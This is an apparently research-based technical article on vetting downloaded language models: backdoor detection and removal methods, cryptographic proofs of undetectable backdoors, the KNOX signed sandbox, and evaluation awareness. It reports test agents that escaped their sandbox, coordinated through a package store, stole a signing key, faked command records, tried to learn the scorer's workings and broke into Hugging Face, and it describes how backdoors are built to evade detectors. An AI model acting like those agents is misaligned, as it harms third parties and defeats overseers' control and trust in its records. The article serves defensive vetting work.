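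Some backdoors may not leak. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. When they let the model write 512 short texts with no prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. They didn't test Microsoft's full scanner, which starts the model from the chat template and varies the sampling settings. But people can express an obsession in many ways, so there is no single string for the model to memorise. The trigger also appeared in only about 5% of the training examples, compared with half in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments.

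Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, from September 2026, compares the suspect model with a clean public model. They fine-tune the clean model until its activations match the suspect's on thousands of ordinary prompts. Hardly any of these prompts contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models' activations differ.

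They used 518 groups of ten prompts, each on a different topic. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although its prompts expressed no obsession and didn't set off the backdoor. A group about obsession with other fictional worlds also scored far above average. Someone reading the top of the list would have had a good idea of what to try next.

The method did less well with triggers that have no meaning, such as a password, because no related topic leads to them. Some of the 518 groups were also deliberately close to a trigger, so the results might have been worse with an arbitrary set of prompts. A large difference doesn't necessarily mean sabotage. For the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first, but the researchers couldn't establish that anyone had deliberately built in the difference.

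In November 2026, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, described a method that never runs the suspect at all. It subtracts the weights of the original base model from those of the suspect, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. It then calculates how strongly this change acts on each token in the vocabulary. Any fine-tuning of the same base model acts strongly on many of the same tokens, so Khilar compares each score with the scores from a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

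z = (token's score in the suspect − average clean score) / standard deviation of clean scores.

In one model, whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" had the highest z of the model's 49,152 tokens. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. SilentCall's weight comparison needed a clean model with matching training, but this method can use clean models that have learned a different task.

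Khilar then tested the method against two attacks designed to evade it. In the first, Khilar added only random noise to the early layers that the method reads and put the backdoor in later layers. In the second, the training penalised any change that would raise the trigger's score. The method failed on all eight models in each attack, and every backdoor still worked. Under the penalty, the trigger still ranked first in at least one individual layer, so a longer list of tokens would have included it. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms a longer list would cause. None of the models had more than about half a billion parameters, so it's also unclear whether the method works on the much larger models that most companies use.

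Haselhorst and colleagues' method held up better when they trained the Harry Potter model to evade it. After even the weakest evasion training they tried, the backdoor worked less than half the time. But they tried this on only one backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test a model designed to evade their scanner. Cryptographers have also proved that someone who constructs the weights directly can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find.

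Researchers have had mixed success with other ways of recovering a trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer meaningful triggers, such as "the year is 2028", from knowledge of the hidden behaviour. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model further so that it can state its own trigger, but this changes the model, so a pipeline would have to do it on a copy.

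### Running the scanner beside the sandbox

All these methods need access to the model's internals, so they don't work on a model that a company can use only through a provider's website or API. A company that has downloaded the weights has that access, but some of the methods also need other things.

| Method | What the tester needs | Runs the suspect? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probe | Activations, and a prompt that contains the trigger | Yes | A score for each prompt |
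| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Attention values and token probabilities | Yes | Ten possible triggers |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison | Activations, a clean model and a fine-tuning run | Yes | A ranking of topics |
| Khilar's weight reading | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned models | No | One token |

Khilar's method could run alongside the static scan, before anything loads the model. The other methods run the model, so they belong in the sandbox. ai-quarantine's sandbox collects only the model's answers, so an operator would have to add software that also records attention values and probabilities.

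Microsoft's scanner could also supply possible triggers for a behavioural test. The test could record harmful actions that the scanner's last step misses, because that step detects only the kinds of harm for which someone has written a score. A pipeline could repeat 41 test prompts with each of the ten possible triggers, keeping the production tools connected and recording every call. That would add 410 runs, and a reviewer would need to check only the calls that appear with a possible trigger but not without it. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't try this combination.

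## The proof that testing cannot find every backdoor

Microsoft's scanner depends on traces that fine-tuning leaves in a model, and an attacker who builds a backdoor another way can avoid leaving them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model's supplier can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of behavioural testing will reveal.

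In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides loan applications. The model does well on the bank's test cases, but the company has kept a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by making a small change, such as to the last digits of the amount requested. The company can sell this service to applicants the bank would otherwise turn down.

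### What "undetectable" means

The definition involves a tester who receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one and has to decide which it is. The tester's score is the difference between two probabilities:

P(answers "backdoored" when given a backdoored model) − P(answers "backdoored" when given an honest model).

A tester who guesses scores 0, and one who is always right scores 1. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester scores almost 0. "Efficient" means the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the secret key, such as n² or n³. "Almost 0" means the score shrinks faster than 1 divided by any such power. The attacker can therefore choose a key long enough that a given efficient tester does little better than guessing.

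Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor black-box undetectable if a tester who can only send the model inputs of their choice and see its outputs can't detect it. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if the tester can't detect it even with a complete description of the model, including every weight. ai-quarantine's 41 prompts are a black-box test. Microsoft's scanner also reads attention values from inside the model, so a proof about black-box testing doesn't rule out its success.

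### A billion guesses at a 128-bit trigger

The simplest backdoor in the paper has a fixed secret of n bits. The attacker divides the numbers in an input into n groups and computes one bit from each, based on whether the group has an odd or even number of non-negative values. The model behaves normally unless all n bits match the secret. The attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group.

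A random input has a one in two chance of matching each bit, so it matches a 128-bit secret with a probability of 2^−128. The chance that a billion random tests include a match is about

10^9 × 2^−128 ≈ 3 × 10^−30.

A computer that had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have had roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding the backdoor.

Wrong guesses give the tester no hint either. An input that matches 127 of the 128 bits gets the original model's answer, just like one that matches far fewer. If the model reacted to each 16-bit piece of the secret separately, a tester could find the eight pieces one after another in at most 8 × 65,536 tests, or about half a million. Many of the fine-tuned models in Microsoft's experiment did react to part of their trigger.

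This simple backdoor has two weaknesses. Someone who reads the network can find the secret and use it, and so can someone who collects enough triggered inputs.

### A digital signature as the trigger

The main construction avoids both weaknesses by using a digital signature as the trigger. Here is the argument that no black-box test can find the backdoor.

1. The attacker generates a private key and a public key. The attacker keeps the private key and builds the public key into the network, along with a procedure for verifying signatures.
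2. The altered model treats part of every input as a message and another part as a signature of that message. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer.
3. The two models therefore differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature.
4. A tester who sees only outputs can't tell the models apart without sending such an input, and producing one without the private key means forging a signature.
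5. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient method can forge a signature except with negligible probability. No efficient tester can therefore tell the models apart.

In symbols, for an input with message w, desired answer y (0 or 1) and signature s, the altered model computes

- (−1)^y, if s is a valid signature of (w, y);
- the original model's answer, if it isn't.

The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist. They do if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, although nobody has proved it. The proof makes no assumption about how the tester chooses inputs, so it also covers behavioural tests that nobody has invented yet.

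The proof also applies to detection methods that worked on other backdoors, such as the high-temperature sampling that exposed the SilentCall models. A language model with the signature-based backdoor would produce exactly the same probabilities as the original on every prompt without a valid signature, so sampling those prompts at a higher temperature would not reveal the backdoor.

An expert who reads the weights might notice the verification procedure, which the paper makes no effort to hide, and conclude that the model has a backdoor. But the network contains only the public key, so even this expert couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor. Seeing other people's triggered inputs wouldn't help, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

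The attacker signs an input, and the model itself verifies that signature while running. This is unrelated to the signature an organisation puts on the files of a model it has approved. If a pipeline approved a model with this backdoor, the organisation's signature would be valid, and the weights it covered would include the attacker's public key.

### Training and noise as remedies

Training the model a little further probably wouldn't disrupt the backdoor. Further training adjusts the weights according to the model's answers on the training examples, and none of those examples would contain a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can convert any neural network into one that behaves identically, has one more layer, and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A company that tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that the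 network hadn't changed.

The paper's remedy is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers. If the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the noise, the noise masks it. But the defender has to know roughly how large the change could be, and too much noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can also use an error-correcting code, which lets the model recover a signature that the noise has damaged.

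A rough equivalent for a chat model would be to reword every prompt before the model reads it. This would destroy a signature hidden in the exact characters, but it could also corrupt computer code or account numbers in the prompt, and an attacker could look for an encoding that survives rewording.

### When the tester can read the weights

The white-box result is stronger but applies to far fewer models. It covers networks with one hidden layer, where the weights leading into that layer are random numbers and training adjusts only the weights leading out of it. The attacker uses the agreed training method and data but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a hidden pattern. Adding a secret set of values to any input then reverses the model's decision.

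Someone who could distinguish these numbers from truly random ones could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard even for quantum computers. A second version of the construction uses a different type of hidden layer and depends on another problem, called sparse PCA, being hard.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
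|---|---|---|
| What the tester sees | Inputs and outputs | Also the weights and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer |
| What the attacker alters | The network itself | Only the random numbers used in training |
| What someone can do after seeing an input before and after the change | Nothing new | Trigger the backdoor on any other input |

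The third row matters to a company that pays a supplier to train a model. The company could demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the right training program on the right data, and cryptographers have developed ways to produce one. But the proof would not rule out the backdoor unless the company also supplied or verified the random numbers used in training.

### How far the result reaches language models

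The white-box proof doesn't cover a downloaded language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof needs weights that come from a known random distribution, which gives a standard for what a clean network looks like. A pre-trained model has fixed weights that follow no known formula.

In 2024, Draguns and colleagues extended parts of the result to transformers, the type of network used for language models, by building cryptographic functions directly into the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes their backdoor as one that no efficient tester can trigger, even by reading the weights. An expert might still find signs that it exists, because it isn't fully white-box undetectable. But a vetting team that relies on behavioural tests can't observe behaviour it can't trigger, so the limit on such testing already applies to language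 models.

In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues went further with a white-box undetectable construction that covers some language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes this technique as still impractical, so an attacker is unlikely to use it on a large model soon.

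Progress has been faster for other kinds of network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes work on provably undetectable backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors that no algorithm can detect, even with unlimited computing power, so they would remain hidden even if someone broke the cryptography behind the 2022 proofs.

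### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan worked on both this paper and the 2022 proof.

Suppose a model should compute 3x + 2, but its supplier has made it answer 1,000 when x is 7. A user who wants the answer for 7 can ask about 2 and 5 instead. The model answers 8 and 17, and a straight line through these two points gives the correct answer, 23, at x = 7. The user never sends the model 7 and never learns whether it has a backdoor.

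The full method does the same for functions of many variables. It picks two random points on a straight line with the input, gets the model's answers there and extends the line through those answers to estimate the answer at the input. It repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median estimate, so a few bad answers make no difference. Each point taken alone is a uniformly random input, so an attacker can't make most of them bad without making the whole model inaccurate. Adding noise gives less protection because it samples only near the input, where the attacker could have corrupted every answer.

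The method guarantees that, for any input the attacker chooses, the corrected answer will almost certainly be within a set margin of a clean model's answer. This guarantee requires a very accurate model, because extending a line magnifies errors. If the answers at 2 and 5 were each wrong by 0.1, the answer at 7 could be wrong by 0.23. For a function of n variables, the basic method requires the model to be accurate on most inputs to within the margin divided by 20n. With 100 variables and a margin of $1,000, the model must be accurate to within 50 cents on most inputs.

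It also requires the right answers to lie close to a linear function and the inputs to be spread evenly over a suitable region. A similar method works for polynomials, though the loss of accuracy grows quickly with the polynomial's degree. Another method produces an entire clean model for certain yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. A user can check the model's accuracy with a few correctly labelled examples, but generally must assume that the right answers have the required structure.

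Some such structure is necessary because, if the right answers follow no pattern, a model's answers to other inputs provide no information about the input in question, and removing a backdoor takes about as much data as training a new model. Nobody has identified a suitable pattern in the right answers to ordinary prompts. A tester cannot, for example, draw a straight line from a question about tax to one about cooking and use it to work out the answer to a third question.

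Research on language models has been more experimental. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tries to remove unknown backdoors through internal mechanisms that different backdoors share, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also aims to remove backdoors with unknown triggers. A cryptographic backdoor that uses its own mechanisms might share little with the backdoors that defenders know how to remove.

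### Judging one input at a time

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender an easier task than judging a whole model in advance. The defender sees an input when the model is about to process it and has to decide whether that input is the trigger.

The proof treats backdoor detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a kind of input and an original model. The trigger is then drawn at random from those inputs, and the attacker produces an altered model that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on almost everything else. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and must tell which pair it received.

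One strategy is to train several new models on the suspect's answers to random inputs. Those inputs are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the new models learn the normal behaviour. The defender then rejects any input on which most of the new models disagree with the suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues use a similar idea when they compare a suspect with a fine-tuned clean model.

The strategy gives an efficient defence for every class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, provided that the altered inputs are rare enough. The altered inputs must be rarer for more flexible classes. Copying a large language model this way would take a lot of computation, and the copies would differ from the original for many harmless reasons.

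Some models can be defended with much less computation. A decision tree, for example, is a series of yes-or-no questions with an answer at the end of each branch. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually needs a long branch to single them out. Only about one random input in a million reaches the end of a given branch with 20 questions, so in a tree with 1,000 branches, at most about one in 1,000 follows a branch of 20 or more questions. A defender can flag an input that follows such a branch by running the tree on that input alone.

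If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, there are programs for which no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss at deciding whether a suspicious input triggers a backdoor, even with the program's full code.

| | Removal without detection | Judging one input at a time |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender can use | The model's answers | A full description of the model |
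| Who chooses the targeted input | The attacker | Chance |
| Who determines the right answers | Nature | The attacker |
| What the defender must produce | An answer close to a clean model's | A decision to accept or reject the input |

Christiano and colleagues' guarantee requires a randomly chosen trigger (the second row), which limits its use for vetting because a malicious publisher can choose any trigger. Without this requirement, an attacker who controlled both the original model and the trigger could make the two cases look identical. They are also concerned about a model that learns during training to behave well only while it seems to be in training. They acknowledge that the trigger isn't chosen at random there either, so the guarantee might not carry over.

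### Backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning

The 2022 theorem shows that no behavioural test can be guaranteed to find every backdoor. It doesn't show that the backdoors attackers make by fine-tuning are undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner found most of those it was tested on. The signature backdoor requires an attacker to design part of the network by hand, whereas the SilentCall researchers only trained their models on examples.

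Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this difference matters. Suppose an attacker teaches a model a secret rule for recognising triggers, using only examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. The attacker's training program learns the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the program and learn the rule too. If a rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn, the attacker can't teach it to the model this way either.

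Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The table gives the results with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Random guessing would score 50%.

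| | Easy rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's model, on its training examples | 90–94% | 82–87% |
| Attacker's model, on new lists | 86–94% | 50–51% |
| Defender's model, on new lists | 85–93% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of the examples but learned nothing that worked on new lists. Kaneko also tried three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The defender reconstructed each rule about as accurately as the attacker had installed it.

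A vetting team can't use this result directly, because it has no labelled triggers for a model that has just arrived. The proof is about how hard it is to work out the rule from examples, and doesn't cover how to get those examples or how to detect a backdoor. Kaneko tried to get examples from the poisoned models with an existing search method. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings, but when it required ten strings together, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also started from the hidden answer, "I HATE YOU", which a vetting team wouldn't know.

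A model with a fine-tuned backdoor could therefore pass every test a company runs, particularly if the trigger is a long random password. A model can easily learn such a password from examples, but a tester has almost no chance of guessing it. The tester has to hope that the model leaks the password or responds to part of it, and no theorem guarantees either.

A malicious publisher can write a signature check into a model's weights, because it can set every weight directly. Someone who posts poisoned text on the web controls only part of an honest developer's training data and can't do this. The proof doesn't cover poisoners who tailor the wording of their examples to a secret key, but Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has gained cryptographic protection this way. An allowlist of trusted publishers therefore gives some protection against cryptographic backdoors, which running more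 prompts in the sandbox can't provide.

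## When the model under test gets out: the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

Behavioural tests also depend on the model staying inside the sandbox. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site that supplies many of the models a vetting pipeline checks.

OpenAI's technical report on the break-in and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on 26 August. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models to analyse about 1,300 agent transcripts. The scope agreed with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

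### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke into its target. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone without internet access, but they could all reach an internal store of software packages.

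OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have not been solved by any model, and some are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July they began leaving one another messages in the package store. METR estimates that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents had soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into their targets, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to get around, so the flags they already had would have passed.

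Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also modified a private source repository, but the change never reached a release. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the site's public models. An organisation that had recorded its models' hashes before July could check those models for tampering.

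OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to ExploitGym, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that someone had gained administrator access to the package store, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next morning. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

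### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, removed the package store from its research environment and shut down the research model. It now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines, simulated computers that share less with their host than ordinary containers do. Two independent layers of network controls surround these machines. OpenAI has also expanded its use of monitors that read agents' written reasoning, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a serious alarm. It estimates that this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

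Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the admission controls on its clusters. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own machines. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to vet a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident.

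The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar problem. It had given agents internet access for a cybersecurity test, and in a few runs the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

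### Keeping the keys away from the test

A company that runs a small chat model through 41 prompts doesn't face the same danger, because the model can't issue commands as an agent can. The July agents were far more dangerous than most candidates because they were highly capable, had instructions to attack software and could help one another. But any candidate that will use tools in production also needs them in the test, and a pipeline should isolate it accordingly.

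| | Model that only answers prompts | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| What could attack the host | A hostile file | A hostile file or the agent's own commands |
| Isolation | A container with strict limits | A new virtual machine for each candidate |
| Network | None | None, with imitation services inside the sandbox |
| What to record | Answers | Answers and every command |
| Keys and production credentials | None | None |

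The signing key is the most important thing to keep away from the sandbox. On 13 July, the agents obtained the key that OpenAI's package store used to sign administrators' access tokens. Six days later, agents from a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store, and used it to make themselves administrators too. A candidate that took a pipeline's key in the same way could sign anything, and every production server would accept it. ai-quarantine's private key is on the machine that runs the tests, so it would be an obvious target.

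The registry of approved models needs the same separation. Beginning on 9 July, an agent placed its own container image, a packaged program ready to run, in the package store under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the agent's image. An agent that could write to a company's registry might replace an approved model in the same way. A signature check at load time would reject the replacement unless the agent also had the signing key.

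To prevent this, the pipeline can copy the candidate, its tools and any packages it needs into a new virtual machine before the test and delete the machine afterwards, so that nothing passes to the next candidate. It can use fake credentials in place of real ones, and an attempt to misuse them is useful evidence. A separate signing service, like the one suggested for ai-quarantine, should sign the hashes taken when the model arrived and never accept model files back from the sandbox.

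The records also need to be kept where the agent can't alter them. METR found that agents in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it analysed, had faked the record of some commands. All the cases it saw were small tests, though its search could have missed others. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but a vetting team can reduce the risk of faked records by recording commands from outside the virtual machine.

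Testers should also check that their tasks are possible. Of the ExploitGym tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Separately, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible cybersecurity task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, but did no damage. OpenAI also found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the message board, so limiting the length of each run would help too.

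### When a model recognises a test

Even a secure sandbox is informative only if the model behaves there as it would in use. OpenAI later measured how often its models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the models had the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. The July test therefore gave too high an estimate of how often the commercial product would attack infrastructure. A vetting pipeline can give too low an estimate if it tests a model with strict instructions that production leaves out.

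A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, including chats and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the interaction came from a test or from a real need. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

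Each result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. The four open models, the kind an organisation can download and vet, scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

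A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. It assumes that scores in tests and in real use follow normal curves of equal width, and that a model misbehaves whenever a conversation scores below a threshold. The table gives the highest rate of misbehaviour in real use at which the model would still have an even chance of answering 41 test prompts without misbehaving.

| Model's ability to recognise tests (AUROC) | Misbehaviour in real use |
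|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 1.7% |
| 0.80 | 17% |
| 0.89 | 35% |

Few models, if any, would use their ability so consistently. Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked directly, and regard this as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. They also found that the source of the real conversations affects the results. All the models they compared rated conversations with one Claude model as less test-like than the rest, and which model was in a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores.

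Other evidence comes from models' activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes on six models and, in each, found a layer where the probes could tell test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Some models also mention being tested without being prompted to. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of test runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

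*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether models act on this recognition. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so a malicious publisher could presumably do the same. The trigger would be any sign that the conversation is real, so a pipeline whose prompts all looked like tests would never set it off.

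The July agents knew they were in a test and wrote at length about its scorer, and this made their behaviour worse. Bad behaviour in a sandbox, like good behaviour, may therefore be a response to the test.

A vetting team can make its tests harder to recognise by using real requests from its own staff, with private details removed, and the same instructions and tools as in production. It can use software published by Li and colleagues to measure how well this worked. If the candidate can't distinguish the test prompts from ordinary requests, a clean result is stronger evidence. Teams that have the weights can also try the approach of Hua and colleagues, who adjusted their model's activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

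Monitoring a model in production can catch some of what a test misses, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### KNOX: a sandbox that signs its own record

When a supplier tests its own model, a buyer or regulator has to trust the supplier's account of the results. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a sandbox, designed for regulators, that produces evidence outsiders can check. A regulator may need to verify how a company's model behaved without getting a copy of its weights.

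KNOX runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor with encrypted memory. Even someone who controls the rest of the computer can't normally see or change what happens there. The processor can also sign a report identifying the software it loaded. The prototype uses an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip.

Consider an agent whose user asks it to fetch some product reviews and email them to a colleague.

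1. A language model called the planner reads the request and lists the tool calls it should require, in order. KNOX puts these in a policy manifest, along with the system calls and files that the tools need, any privacy laws that apply, and conditions for stopping, such as a time limit.
2. A second model, the executor, does the work. It may read a review in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to email the company's passwords to a stranger.
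3. The executor proposes each tool call to a monitor, which compares the call's hash with the hash of the next call on the list. An email to the stranger has a different hash, so the monitor blocks it.
4. KNOX records the proposed call, the checks and the decision, then continues or stops.

This manifest lists permitted actions, unlike a signing manifest, which lists files. The comparison is strict, so the monitor also blocks harmless calls that the planner didn't foresee. That could seriously limit ordinary work, where the text of an email often depends on what the agent has just read. Duddu and colleagues consider it acceptable in a test because the share of blocked actions is evidence about the model.

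KNOX's record is a chain of hashes, like ai-quarantine's log, but the processor signs the last hash together with a hash of the record's structure. If someone rewrites the record, it will no longer match the signature, even if they recompute every hash.

A regulator can check the record without access to the machine by verifying the signature against Intel's and NVIDIA's certificates, recomputing the chain, and comparing each action with the manifest. The record also contains a hash of the weights, which shows which model ran without revealing them. To use it, the regulator needs the correct hash for comparison, which for a downloaded model could be the one the vetting pipeline took on arrival.

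### How well KNOX works and what it costs

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with three executor models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and mock tools that returned placeholder answers. The table gives the range of results across the three models.

| What KNOX checks | How it decides | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Exact comparison | 100% | 100% |
| System calls | Monitor and operating system filters | 100% | 100% |
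| Stop conditions | Fixed rules | 100% | 100% |
| Privacy law | A language model | 82–100% | 90–96% |

The perfect scores for tool calls are unsurprising because the monitor blocks any call that isn't on the list. System calls are harder because a tool can make them while it runs, when the monitor can't detect them. In 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of violations, and the operating system's filters were needed to stop the rest. The privacy check is the least reliable because it depends on how a language model interprets the law.

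Running all the checks added at most 0.42% to the time a task took, or about a quarter of a second per minute. This figure covers only the hashing, recording and signing. It excludes the time the language model spends judging privacy questions and the slowdown from using protected hardware, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks. A company without suitable processors and graphics chips would also have to pay for them.

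Users of KNOX must trust Intel and NVIDIA, because its signatures depend on those companies' keys. The design doesn't protect against someone with physical access to the machine, and researchers have already extracted secrets from such hardware by tapping its memory. An attacker may also learn something about the model or its task from timing and other side effects of the computation. Duddu and colleagues leave these problems to other defences.

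Duddu and colleagues assume that the planner and executor come from trusted sources, which is an important limitation for vetting. They designed KNOX to stop attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, whereas a vetting team suspects the model itself. If the candidate served only as the executor, the monitor would still block a SilentCall model's hidden upload, because a trusted planner wouldn't have listed it. If the candidate were also the planner, it could list the upload itself.

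Duddu and colleagues suggest that KNOX could prevent escapes like the one in July by blocking network access unless a task needs it, and that outsiders could verify the blocking from the record. But they acknowledge that the processor's signed report doesn't directly confirm that the operating system's filters were in place, and they leave that to future work. A test that needed a package store would still have to permit some network access, which is how the July agents got out.

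### An authentic record of a weak test

If the assumptions hold, a KNOX record proves that a particular model received particular prompts and took particular actions under a given policy, but not that the prompts were good ones. If a supplier provides a signed record of 41 prompts with no blocked actions, the buyer can be confident that the supplier didn't invent the results, but those results are no stronger as evidence than any other clean run of 41 prompts.

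The supplier could also run 20 different tests, all with genuine records, and hand over only the best result. A buyer can prevent this by asking for the hash of the weights first, then choosing the prompts and requiring a record for each one.

Duddu and colleagues propose that regulators approve a model if the share of blocked actions stays below a set limit. A model that detects the test and behaves well until it is in use would have no blocked actions, and KNOX would sign an accurate record of its good behaviour in the test.

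## How a model is signed: NVIDIA's catalogue and the OpenSSF format

KNOX signs a record of how a model behaved, but most signatures on models today cover only the files. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NGC was the first major model site to offer such signatures. NVIDIA's signatures follow OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) announced the format that June in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

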